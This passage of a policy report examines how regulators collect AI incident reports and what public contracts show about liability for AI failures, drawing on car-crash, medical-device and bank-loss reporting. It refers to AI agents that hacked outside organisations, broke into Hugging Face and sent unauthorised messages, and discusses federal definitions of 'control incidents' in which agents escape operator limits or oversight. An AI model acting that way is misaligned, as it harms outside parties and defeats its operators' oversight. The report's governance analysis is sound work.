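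If the lawyers are right, the gap is large, because all the agent incidents described earlier happened during training, testing or internal work. In these settings, companies use their newest models and sometimes switch off safeguards to see what the models can do.

### What the AI Office did next

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened a complaints tool and separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models.

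*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said publicly that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies.

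A formal request is harder to ignore than an invitation to cooperate, because the Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer or for giving misleading information. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report an incident under the EU Act at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. California's fines can reach $1 million per violation. If that company thought it had a 5% chance of getting caught, its expected fine for not reporting would be up to €60 million in the EU and up to $50,000 per violation in California.

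The Commission has also tried to make reporting less frightening. Its reporting template for the most powerful models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a claimant could still use the facts in the report if a court ordered their release.

Outsiders know about the EU investigation mainly from a journalist's report and a few sentences in speeches. The companies' answers are confidential. The public may eventually see an enforcement decision, but if the AI Office is satisfied with the answers, it may never publish the details.

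### The federal guidance of October 2026

The US government has started with voluntary guidance. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA handles signals intelligence and the security of sensitive government networks, and CISA protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattacks. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The ten practices apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

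The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so the trick alone isn't a control incident.

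This definition suits 2026 much better than California's does. It covers the Hugging Face break-in without requiring proof of deception or catastrophic risk. It probably also covers the unauthorised messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, before the agents had attacked anyone. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too. The clinic's triage system would not qualify, because it was doing the job the clinic gave it, though badly.

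The last three practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies, and recommends that companies reconstruct what their agents did, look for root causes and keep tamper-resistant logs. It also recommends that developers give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, which could help an organisation that finds an unknown agent in its systems.

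A separate White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is planning a broader reporting process. According to Hoefer, the task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for AI labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules.

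No statute clearly gives legal force to the word "must", so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that refused. Companies that sell to the government or depend on its goodwill would probably comply anyway. According to Fischer and Presta, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work. If reports go mainly to security agencies, researchers probably won't get to read many of them. An annual count of control incidents and near misses, with the total hours that agents ran, would reveal few secrets and still be very useful to researchers.

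### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

Regulators can also demand records under older laws that don't mention AI. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

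The FTC can investigate whether a company misled customers about its safeguards without having to show that an event was a "critical safety incident". The investigation may require the company to produce internal emails, earlier warnings and test results, which could reveal far more than the short statement California requires.

The FTC generally keeps what it collects in an investigation confidential, and the public can't obtain it through freedom-of-information requests. The public may eventually see a complaint or a settlement, but the FTC will have chosen the facts that support its case. If it closes the investigation without a public statement, researchers will learn almost nothing. Companies may also respond to investigations as they do to private lawsuits, by writing less down.

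The agency has another power that would suit researchers better. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a general study, then publish findings without revealing trade secrets. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about companion chatbots. It could likewise order every large AI provider to report how many incidents it had logged, how it defined them and how much people had used its systems. The providers would all have to answer the same questions, which the large commercial surveys can't guarantee.

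### Crash reports without the story

Under some older reporting rules, regulators collect reports of failures but keep part of the record confidential. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

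NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, contained 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla had reported 273 of the 392. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank companies, because it had no data on the miles driven and some cars send their makers far more crash data than others. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) mentions a later count of more than 736 reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot between 2019 and 2023.

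Tesla asked for confidentiality for nearly all of its written accounts of crashes in the years that followed. Researchers could often see the date, the place and the car's speed, but not what the car had done. They could therefore count the crashes but not tell whether the software had missed an obstacle or another driver had run a red light.

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal recovered some of the missing accounts by matching Tesla's federal reports with state crash reports. Tesla had reported more than 1,000 crashes, and the newspaper obtained details of 222. In 44 of these, the Tesla had veered suddenly while using Autopilot, and in 31 it had failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. These proportions may not hold for the other crashes, because the sample depended on which state records the journalists could get. But the details reveal much more about what goes wrong than a table of dates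 and speeds does.

Police often write their own report of a car crash, but when an AI agent misbehaves on a company's servers, the company may hold the only record. Redacting the company's report would therefore leave the public knowing less about an AI incident than about a crash, and California withholds AI incident reports entirely.

Written accounts can be wrong as well as missing. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, a $500,000 fine. Investigators could establish what happened because there was video, which is a good reason to make AI companies preserve their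 logs.

NHTSA also found, when it closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, that Tesla didn't know about every crash because the company mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. If the same share held for cars using Autopilot, Tesla might know about fewer than a fifth of the crashes that police would record.

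### Medical-device reports outside the public database

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. It publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE. But for about 20 years, it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and the summaries did not go into MAUDE.

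The FDA understandably accepted summaries, because reading thousands of nearly identical reports about a familiar fault leaves staff less time for new dangers. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually. The FDA could analyse the summaries, but doctors and patients couldn't, and many didn't know the summaries existed.

Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the programme's hidden files since 2016. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden files received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. One surgeon who had seen a stapler jam during an operation searched MAUDE afterwards and found little sign of a wider problem. A former head of the FDA said he hadn't known about the programme.

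The FDA ended the programme that year and released records of about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. The figures for surgical staplers changed a great deal:

| Surgical stapler reports | Individual reports, January 2011 to March 2018 | All reports, 2011 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | More than 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | More than 32,000 | 98,404 |
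| Total | More than 41,000 | 109,997 |

The nine extra months in the second column can't explain why the number of malfunctions tripled. The number of deaths hardly changed, as expected, because companies had to report deaths individually. Someone who checked only the deaths would have thought the public database was nearly complete. The FDA later put the staplers in a stricter regulatory class.

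The full count shows that a hospital comparing devices had been working from less than half of the reports. It doesn't give the risk of using a stapler, because that also requires data on how often staplers were used. If an AI regulator published only reports of deaths and catastrophes, a hospital choosing a triage system could be misled in the same way.

The FDA's replacement programme suggests a reasonable compromise. Companies can still summarise certain malfunctions, but the summaries appear in the public MAUDE database. For AI, a company could file a full report the first time a kind of failure occurs, then a public count of repeats every three months. California's annual summary will also combine incidents, but readers won't be able to connect them to a product.

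### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the AI governance research group published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
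4. Make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan and complete repairs, and share the lessons across the industry.

With better identification of agents, Hugging Face could have known whose agents were involved before it announced the break-in. A duty to investigate could have covered OpenAI's safeguards, which METR's agreement with the company excluded. Dixon and Frase had already proposed an independent AI investigation agency in 2024, modeled on transport accident boards.

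Requiring reports of near misses is the most expensive recommendation and perhaps the most useful. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns that sweeping requirements would burden companies and could produce information of little use. He would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

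The workload for regulators may be manageable. If companies sent 10,000 near-miss reports a year and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Large developers could easily write the reports, but a small clinic would find it harder, which is a good reason to require them from large developers first. To reduce the work further, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent incidents periodically and, during an emergency, send a brief notice first and the details later.

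Low-value reports are a bigger problem. A company that fears a fine for missing something has a reason to report every strange output, and regulators could miss an important warning among thousands of trivial ones. The federal definition of a control near miss would help, because it requires a foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent escaping its limits. Regulators would also need the power, as Arnold and Llerena recommend, to change the categories as they learn which reports are useful. Regulators should probably expect to collect too much in the first year.

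Thierer also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, answers that a well-designed system reduces this risk, because a company that took part, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have documents showing that it had acted reasonably. But the same documents would help the plaintiff if the company had ignored warnings, and a company can't always know in advance whether it will act on them.

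SB 53 deals with only part of this fear. It keeps reports out of public-records requests, but its reporting section doesn't stop an injured person from asking a court for the company's own copy. A safe harbour could also waive the regulator's fines for faults that a company reports promptly, or keep the report out of court, as the patient safety act generally does. Keeping reports out of court would probably make them more candid, but it would harm injured people more than waiving fines would.

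GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody knows how much protection AI companies need. Introducing a safe harbour in only New York or Illinois wouldn't reveal much, because the same few developers will have to report the same incidents to both states, even though the states share a definition, a deadline and an approximate start date. Near misses would be a better test because neither state requires companies to report them. A regulator could protect near-miss reports about some kinds of failure for two years and leave other kinds unprotected.

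The number of reports alone wouldn't answer the question, since companies might file more reports about harmless events. Inspectors could also pick random days from each developer's logs, identify the near misses themselves and check how many the company had reported, much as the US health inspectors did with harmed patients. This would require legal access to the logs, and enough computing power and expertise to read them.

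## What public contracts show about liability for AI failures

Incident reports don't show who paid for a failure, and the clinic's contract with its provider is private. The public can read three other kinds of contract: standard terms that AI providers post online, contracts that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and contracts of public bodies. None is a fair sample of AI contracts, but together they give a good idea of what providers offer a customer with little bargaining power.

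### Standard terms on providers' websites

Several of the largest providers limit what a business customer can recover to about a year of payments. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the limit at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI used the same period in its services agreement of May 2025 and in an older version, the *Business Terms*. A newer OpenAI agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Its machine-written summary again gives the limit as 12 months' payments. ConductAtlas' *Service Availability, Warranties, and Limitation of Liability* also reports a 12-month cap for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to AI models.

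The same companies protect customers much better against copyright claims. If a publisher sues a business over text the business generated with Claude, Anthropic will generally defend the business and pay the damages, and the cap doesn't apply. Google Cloud offers two indemnities of this kind, one for the data it used to train its models and one for what the models produce.

| Provider | Limit on claims for an ordinary failure | Intellectual property claims over AI output |
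|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees from the previous 12 months | Covered, outside the cap |
| OpenAI | Payments in the 12 months before the event | Covered, outside the cap |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Payments in the last 12 months | Some cover, outside the cap |
| Microsoft | Depends on the customer's separate licensing agreement | Covered if the customer meets several conditions |

These indemnities have many exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers lose the protection if they modify the output or ignore a relevant safety feature. OpenAI also doesn't cover features still in testing. Anthropic doesn't cover claims that an output uses a patented invention. Even without these exceptions, the indemnities wouldn't help the clinic, because marking a cancer referral as routine doesn't infringe anyone's intellectual property.

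### How the cap works in practice

A customer may recover much less than the cap. Anthropic's terms, for example, exclude indirect losses, lost profits and lost data. If an arbitrator applied these terms to the clinic and decided that only $120,000 of its $1.5 million loss was direct, the clinic could recover at most $120,000, even though its cap is $200,000.

The cap also depends on how long the customer has been paying. A clinic that pays monthly and discovers a serious fault after two months has paid only about $33,000, so it can't recover more than that. The cap is therefore lowest just after installation, when the clinic knows least about how the system fails.

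Small differences in wording could matter too. OpenAI's 2025 agreement counts the 12 months before the event that caused the loss. Anthropic's terms refer to "the previous 12 months" without giving a date to count back from. If a customer stopped using the service after a failure and brought a claim 13 months later, Anthropic could argue that the customer had paid nothing in the relevant period. An arbitrator might well reject this argument, but a customer can't be sure of that from the terms.

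OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct (roughly, extreme carelessness and deliberate wrongdoing). Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, though they apply only as far as the law allows. An exception like OpenAI's makes the incident record much more valuable. Suppose the clinic's contract had one, and internal messages showed that the provider's managers had ignored two warnings about faint scans. The clinic could then try to recover all $1.5 million instead of $200,000, so keeping those messages private could save the provider $1.3 million.

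### When the customer has to protect the provider

Some contracts instead require the customer to indemnify the vendor. Microsoft's terms do this for "high-risk use" of its online services, which includes any use where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. If anybody sues over such a use, the customer must cover Microsoft's damages and legal fees, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. No cap in the customer's other agreements limits this duty.

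Sorting cancer referrals probably counts as high-risk use. If the clinic had built its own triage system on a Microsoft service, and a patient won $3 million from Microsoft, the clinic would owe Microsoft the whole amount plus its legal costs. Courts in some places might refuse to enforce the clause. But it could be the most expensive term in the contract, and a reader who checked only the cap on Microsoft's liability would miss it.

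OpenAI's November 2026 terms also make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. Users have to set suitable limits, supervise the agents and review their actions. OpenAI's services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to a separate clause. These terms don't stop an injured outsider from suing OpenAI, since the outsider never agreed to them, but they help OpenAI argue that the customer was at fault.

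Many customers also buy AI from a company that bought it from another company. Law Insider, a contract search website, has a page called *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* that lists three software agreements binding the buyer to the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms. The clinic can recover at most $200,000 from its provider. If the provider built the triage system on Claude and pays Anthropic $50,000 a year, it can recover at most $50,000 from Anthropic, or about 3% of the $1.5 million loss, even if the model caused all of it.

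Anyone studying a particular failure also needs the terms that applied when it happened. ConductAtlas counted 16 changes to the Bedrock terms in 12 months. In September 2025, AWS revised the indemnity and liability sections of its main customer agreement to mention limits set by law. Google Cloud publishes a dated summary of its changes, which makes this research much easier.

### The figures from TermScout

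The terms of a few famous companies don't show what the rest of the market does. The most quoted figures on the wider market come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a 2025 article published by CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. It uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout to compare AI vendors with companies that sell other software as an online service.

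| What the contract contains | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| A cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| A promise that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| A promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims.

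The two promises with the 17% figure are easy to confuse, and neither guarantees that an AI system is accurate. Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to providing its service, but offers the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that its output is correct. OpenAI's 2025 agreement promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, but a mistake may not break that promise if the documentation warns that the system makes mistakes.

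The article doesn't give the number of AI contracts, name the vendors or explain how TermScout selected them. It mentions "thousands of IT services agreements", but this appears to describe the company's whole collection. With a random sample of 50 AI contracts, the margin of error on the 88% would be about 9 percentage points, so the difference from 81% could easily be chance. The gap between 17% and 42% would be too large to attribute to chance even in a sample that small.

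But a biased sample could produce a gap of any size. TermScout certifies contracts as fair, so it benefits if buyers think uncertified AI contracts are bad. The bias could also go the other way, because vendors that want a certificate may have better terms than those that don't.

ConductAtlas provides a rough check on the most common term. It records the category that includes AWS's liability limit on 284 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or about 81%. This matches TermScout's figure for online software, but the match may be a coincidence because the category also includes clauses on warranties and service availability.

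The percentages also don't reflect how strong the terms are. A cap of one month's fees counts the same as a cap of ten years' fees, and an indemnity counts no matter how many exceptions it has. Each vendor presumably counts once, regardless of how many customers it has. All five of the large providers mentioned here offer some protection against intellectual property claims, so the share of AI customers who have it is probably well above 33%.

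Some web pages misreport the 88% as the share of AI vendors that cap their liability at one month's fees. Mack writes that vendors frequently use fixed caps below industry norms but gives no amounts, and Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all use 12 months' fees. For the clinic, one month's fees would be about $16,700, a twelfth of its actual cap. Some smaller vendors may well set their caps that low, and a customer in its second month with Anthropic might have paid only one month's fees, but the TermScout figures don't show how common such low caps are.

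### Contracts filed with the SEC

Securities law can make negotiated contracts public. Companies with publicly traded shares in the US have to file their "material contracts" with the SEC. Adelson and Nyarko (2025) explain in *The Material Contracts Corpus* that these are contracts that are important to the company and made outside the ordinary course of business. Companies also have to file some ordinary-course contracts, including those on which their business substantially depends.

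The clinic wouldn't have to file its contract, because it has no public shareholders. Even if the provider were listed, it would have to file the contract only if it depended heavily on this clinic, because selling triage systems is its ordinary business.

Anthropic came under these rules when it registered its shares in 2026, but they don't require it to file its agreements with ordinary business customers. An AI developer is more likely to have to file contracts for large purchases of computing power, since it can't train or run its models without them. These contracts could show who bears the loss when a data centre is late or breaks down, but they wouldn't show who pays when a model misleads a doctor.

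Companies can also redact parts of the exhibits they file. Since 2019 they have been able to do this without asking the SEC first, as long as the redacted information is immaterial and they treat it as confidential. They have to mark each redaction, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. A reader might learn that a contract caps liability but find the amount redacted.

Adelson and Nyarko have made the filings far easier to study. They searched about 3.5 million filings from January 2000 to March 2023 and collected 1,038,766 contracts, which anyone can download. They then trained a language model on 1,993 hand-labelled examples to sort the contracts by type.

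Few of the million contracts resemble the clinic's. Employment agreements make up 38.8% of the filings, and agreements about debt, shares and similar financing another 28.9%. Services and supply contracts, the category most likely to include purchases of AI, make up only 7.2%, or 89,840 filings. In tests, about 13% of the contracts that the model put in this category belonged elsewhere, which would leave roughly 78,000. Some of these are amendments, which may contain only the changed wording.

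The dates are an even bigger limitation, because the collection ends less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and so can hold hardly any contracts for the kind of AI that businesses buy today. The collection would still make a useful baseline. A researcher could measure how liability caps in software contracts changed over two decades, then apply the same method to newer filings to see whether AI contracts differ.

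The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, is much smaller but has more detail on the clauses themselves. It contains 510 commercial contracts from SEC filings. Lawyers and law students marked 41 kinds of information in them, including liability caps, uncapped liability and promises not to disparage the other party, but not indemnities. The label for liability caps also covers time limits for bringing a claim, so counting that label would overstate the number of caps.

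CUAD was designed to train software to find clauses, not to estimate how common they are. A researcher could use its labels to build a tool that finds liability caps in the 89,840 services and supply filings, then check a sample by hand. The results would describe large deals by listed companies well, but would provide little evidence about the terms a clinic accepts by clicking "I agree".

### Contracts that governments have to release

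Public bodies buy ordinary AI products under contracts that people can request, so their records fill some of this gap. Politico got its 11 hospital software contracts this way. But requests about algorithms have often produced disappointing results.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 states. They asked about six programs that governments used for decisions such as where to send police patrols and which reports of child abuse to investigate. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Contractors' claims of trade secrecy were one obstacle. Agencies also hadn't created suitable records or insisted that contractors disclose enough.

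That is one success in 42, but Brauneis and Goodman were seeking something harder to get than a contract. They wanted to know how the algorithms worked, which many agencies had never been told. An agency must at least have a copy of a contract it signed. A researcher who asked only for the liability and indemnity clauses would probably do better, since those clauses contain no source code and few real trade secrets.

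*Outsourced & Automated* (2023), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, drew on several hundred state contracts for automated decision-making. A collection of that size can show which companies sell to many states and whether they offer each one the same terms. But it covers only the contracts that researchers could identify as involving AI, and a state may buy a benefits system with an AI component under a contract that never mentions AI.

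Some public purchases don't leave a detailed contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. They found that cities get some AI tools outside the usual purchasing process, for example because the tool is free or cheap enough to avoid a formal competition. In those cases, the city may have just accepted the vendor's online terms. Seven cities are too few to show how often this happens, but the interviews suggest that a search of formal contracts will miss many small purchases.

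Governments also get different contract terms than private customers do. The standard Google Cloud agreement applies California law to most American customers but does not specify a governing law for cities, counties and states. US federal purchasing rules make some standard software terms unenforceable, including clauses that would commit an agency to open-ended indemnity. Microsoft's rule on high-risk use might therefore not bind a federal hospital, although it could bind a private clinic. A study of federal contracts alone would overstate how well AI customers are protected.

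Public contracts are probably the best available source on negotiated AI purchases. A researcher could send 200 public hospitals the same request for the liability, indemnity and confidentiality clauses in their AI contracts, then report how many refused, redacted or failed to answer. If hospitals that bought from one vendor kept refusing while others released everything, that vendor's confidentiality terms would be a likely reason.

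### Negotiated changes and payments after a failure

Large private customers often don't accept the published terms. Google Cloud tells customers who signed an offline version of its agreement that the online terms don't apply to them. For everyone else, an individual order form overrides most of the main agreement. A researcher who had the main agreement but not the order form could get the liability cap wrong.

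News reports rarely supply the missing contract terms. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the software company ServiceNow for three years. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose the terms, though the Wall Street Journal learned that ServiceNow had made a revenue commitment. No public information shows who would pay if an OpenAI model damaged a ServiceNow customer's business.

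Customers may not be free to disclose the terms they negotiated. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids either side from making any public statement about their relationship or the agreement without written permission. A hospital that wanted to tell other hospitals it had negotiated a higher liability cap might reasonably think it needed OpenAI's consent, even though the clause isn't aimed at discussion of product faults.

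Companies can also change a contract through a side letter, a separate document that alters or adds to the main agreement. Many standard terms limit this with a clause under which the written agreement replaces all earlier promises. If a salesperson assured the clinic by email that the provider would "make it right" after any mistake, the clinic might not be able to enforce that promise. But the parties can still sign an amendment later, and an outsider who has only the original contract won't know about it.

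Actual payments are the hardest to observe. A provider may refund more than the cap requires to keep an important customer, or dispute a valid claim until a small customer gives up. If two clinics had the same $200,000 cap, one could receive $400,000 and the other nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes with business customers to arbitration, so most of these outcomes never appear in a court file. In parts of Asia and Latin America, Google Cloud treats even the existence of an arbitration as confidential, and a party that needs a court to enforce the result must ask for a private hearing.

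## Pooled and anonymized data on contracts and claims

The clinic could find out which liability caps other clinics negotiated, and what providers paid after a failure, if enough clinics gave their records to someone who would combine them and remove the names. The combined contracts would form an anonymized contract database. Similar pools already exist for software purchases, company acquisitions and bank losses, though nobody designed them for AI.

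### From a signed contract to a published table

Suppose the clinic joins a pool at a university. It sends its contract, along with the order form and any amendments, because these can change the cap. It also gives the type of AI system, the year and the annual fee.

Two trained readers then answer the same questions about every contract, such as whether it caps the provider's liability, how large the cap is and which claims fall outside it. They record the clinic's $200,000 cap as "1.0 times annual fees." If the readers disagree, a third decides. The readers need written rules for cases such as caps based on fees already paid, which are lower for new customers. Software trained on public contract collections could do the first reading, with people checking a sample.

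Next, the pool removes anything that could identify the parties. Deleting the names isn't enough, because others in the business might recognise a children's hospital in Alaska that signed on March 3 for $187,400. The pool could keep only the year, a range for the fee and a broad region. Unusual terms are harder to hide. If only one provider promises to pay for repeat appointments after a misfiled letter, the promise identifies the provider. The pool could record the promise as "other remedy," but then other clinics wouldn't learn about a term they might want to copy.

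The pool also needs a minimum group size, such as never publishing a figure for fewer than five clinics. Suppose that, of 40 clinics, 3 have caps below 12 months' fees, 22 have caps of exactly 12 months' fees and 15 have higher caps. If the pool left out only the figure for the first group, a reader could still calculate it as 40 − 22 − 15 = 3. The pool would have to merge the first two groups and report that 25 clinics have caps of 12 months' fees or less.

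Someone who can query the database repeatedly can get around the minimum. Suppose six clinics have an average cap of $300,000 in June. One leaves, and the other five average $200,000 in July. The six caps totaled $1.8 million and the remaining five total $1 million, so the clinic that left had a cap of $800,000. The pool could prevent this by updating its tables only once a year, or by refusing searches that differ by just a few contracts. It could still let approved researchers study individual records on its own computers.

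### Negotiated software contracts

In 2022 Legal Evolution, a blog about the legal industry, published figures from TermScout on contracts for low-risk IT purchases under US law. TermScout had coded 880 standard forms written by vendors, 117 written by customers and 289 negotiated agreements. The analysis divided liability into four questions: whether a cap exists, what falls outside it, which types of damages the customer can recover, and what exceptions apply to the limit on those types. The results were public, and readers could request free trial access to TermScout's own site.

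| Term | Vendors' forms | Customers' forms | Negotiated agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | Almost 97% | About 47% | Almost 93% |
| Exceptions to the cap | Almost 43% | Almost 13% | Over 75% |
| Separate, usually higher cap for some claims | Over 6% | Under 1% | Over 32% |
| Limit on the types of damages | Nearly 100% | Under 29% | Over 94% |

Customers almost never removed the cap, but they often got exceptions to it. The most common cap in negotiated agreements was 12 months' fees, which applied in 39% of them. Roughly 30% had a higher defined amount, and 3.5%, or about ten agreements, had a lower cap.

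More than 40% of the negotiated agreements exempted death or personal injury from the cap. With that exception, the clinic might recover much of the compensation it paid to patients, not just $200,000. But a triage system isn't a low-risk purchase, and vendors may resist the exception most strongly when their product could injure someone.

The sample also makes a large difference. In 2022, TermScout's data showed a cap in almost 97% of vendors' forms, but Mack's later article, also using TermScout data, gave 81% for online software generally. Vendors may have changed their terms, but a different mix of contracts could also explain the gap. A sample of 289 agreements would also give a clinic few similar contracts to compare with its own. If 5% came from healthcare, there would be about 14, and dividing those by clinic size would leave groups too small to publish.

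### Terms from company acquisitions

Buyers and sellers of companies have much better benchmarks. SRS Acquiom's *2025 M&A Deal Terms Study* (2025) covers more than 2,200 acquisitions of private companies, worth $505 billion, that closed from 2019 to 2024. Most of the deals were never publicly reported, but SRS Acquiom could collect their terms because it provides payment and other services for such deals. Wallen's *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (2026) describes a newer edition that covers more than 2,300 deals.

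SRS Acquiom codes the agreements in a format similar to that of an American Bar Association study. That study used 139 publicly available agreements, according to Goulston & Storrs' *2025 ABA Private Target M&A Deal Points Study* (2026). Researchers can therefore compare the two to check whether contracts that become public differ from those that stay private. A private AI contract database would allow the same check on public AI contracts.

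SRS Acquiom publishes summary tables but keeps the underlying database proprietary. It advertises searches across more than 150 attributes, which help customers learn "what's market" during a negotiation (SRS Acquiom, 2025).

When somebody sells a company, they make promises about it, for example that it has no hidden debts. If a promise turns out to be false, the buyer can usually claim for a limited time. The study found notably more deals in 2024 in which the seller's general promises ended as soon as the sale closed, leaving the buyer no time to claim.

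That doesn't simply shift risk to buyers, because many of them have insurance against false promises. Seyfarth's *2025 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2025) reports that caps on what sellers must repay are typically far lower in insured deals. SRS Acquiom identified such insurance in about 42% of its 2024 deals and warns that buyers don't always disclose it. An AI contract database should record insurance too. Otherwise a clinic with a low cap and good insurance would look worse off than one with a higher cap and no insurance.

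### Banks that share their losses

Pooled loss records can show how much failures cost, while contracts show who should pay. For more than 20 years, banks have shared records of operational losses from causes such as fraud, mistakes and failed computer systems. Over a dozen large banks planned their association, ORX. They chose to incorporate it in Switzerland because of the country's privacy and confidentiality laws, according to Risk.net's *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*.

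ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* holds more than a million losses, worth over €500 billion, from more than 80 banks. Banks submit their losses quarterly using a common, public reporting standard, and ORX checks the submissions before members can see them. Members can download summaries and anonymised records of individual events, but outsiders can't join the global service. According to ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange*, most financial firms can subscribe to one of six regional services instead.

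Banks have good reasons to contribute. A single bank has few very large losses of its own, so it needs other banks' records to estimate how large the next one could be. International banking rules also made these estimates useful for calculating how much capital a bank should hold. Only members get the global data, which discourages free riding.

ORX can also compare losses with the size of the banks. Its first public report covered 63,554 events and €21.8 billion of losses over five years. The 36 members had a combined annual income of more than €1,280 billion, according to Risk.net's *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. Dividing the losses by five years of that income gives about 0.3%, which understates the true rate because many members joined partway through. An AI loss pool would need a similar measure of scale, such as the number of letters each system had sorted.

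AI deployers could copy the common standard and the central checks. The incentive would be harder to copy, because no rule requires a clinic to estimate its future AI losses. The pool would also omit any AI-related loss that a clinic blamed on something else, such as a busy department.

### Learning from finished malpractice claims

Medicine has pools of closed malpractice claims, meaning claims that have been paid, decided in court or dropped. Since the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists has had doctors read insurers' files on these claims and record the facts on standard forms without names. The doctors found that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems, which strengthened the argument for better monitoring during operations. No single hospital would have seen enough of these injuries to notice the pattern so clearly.

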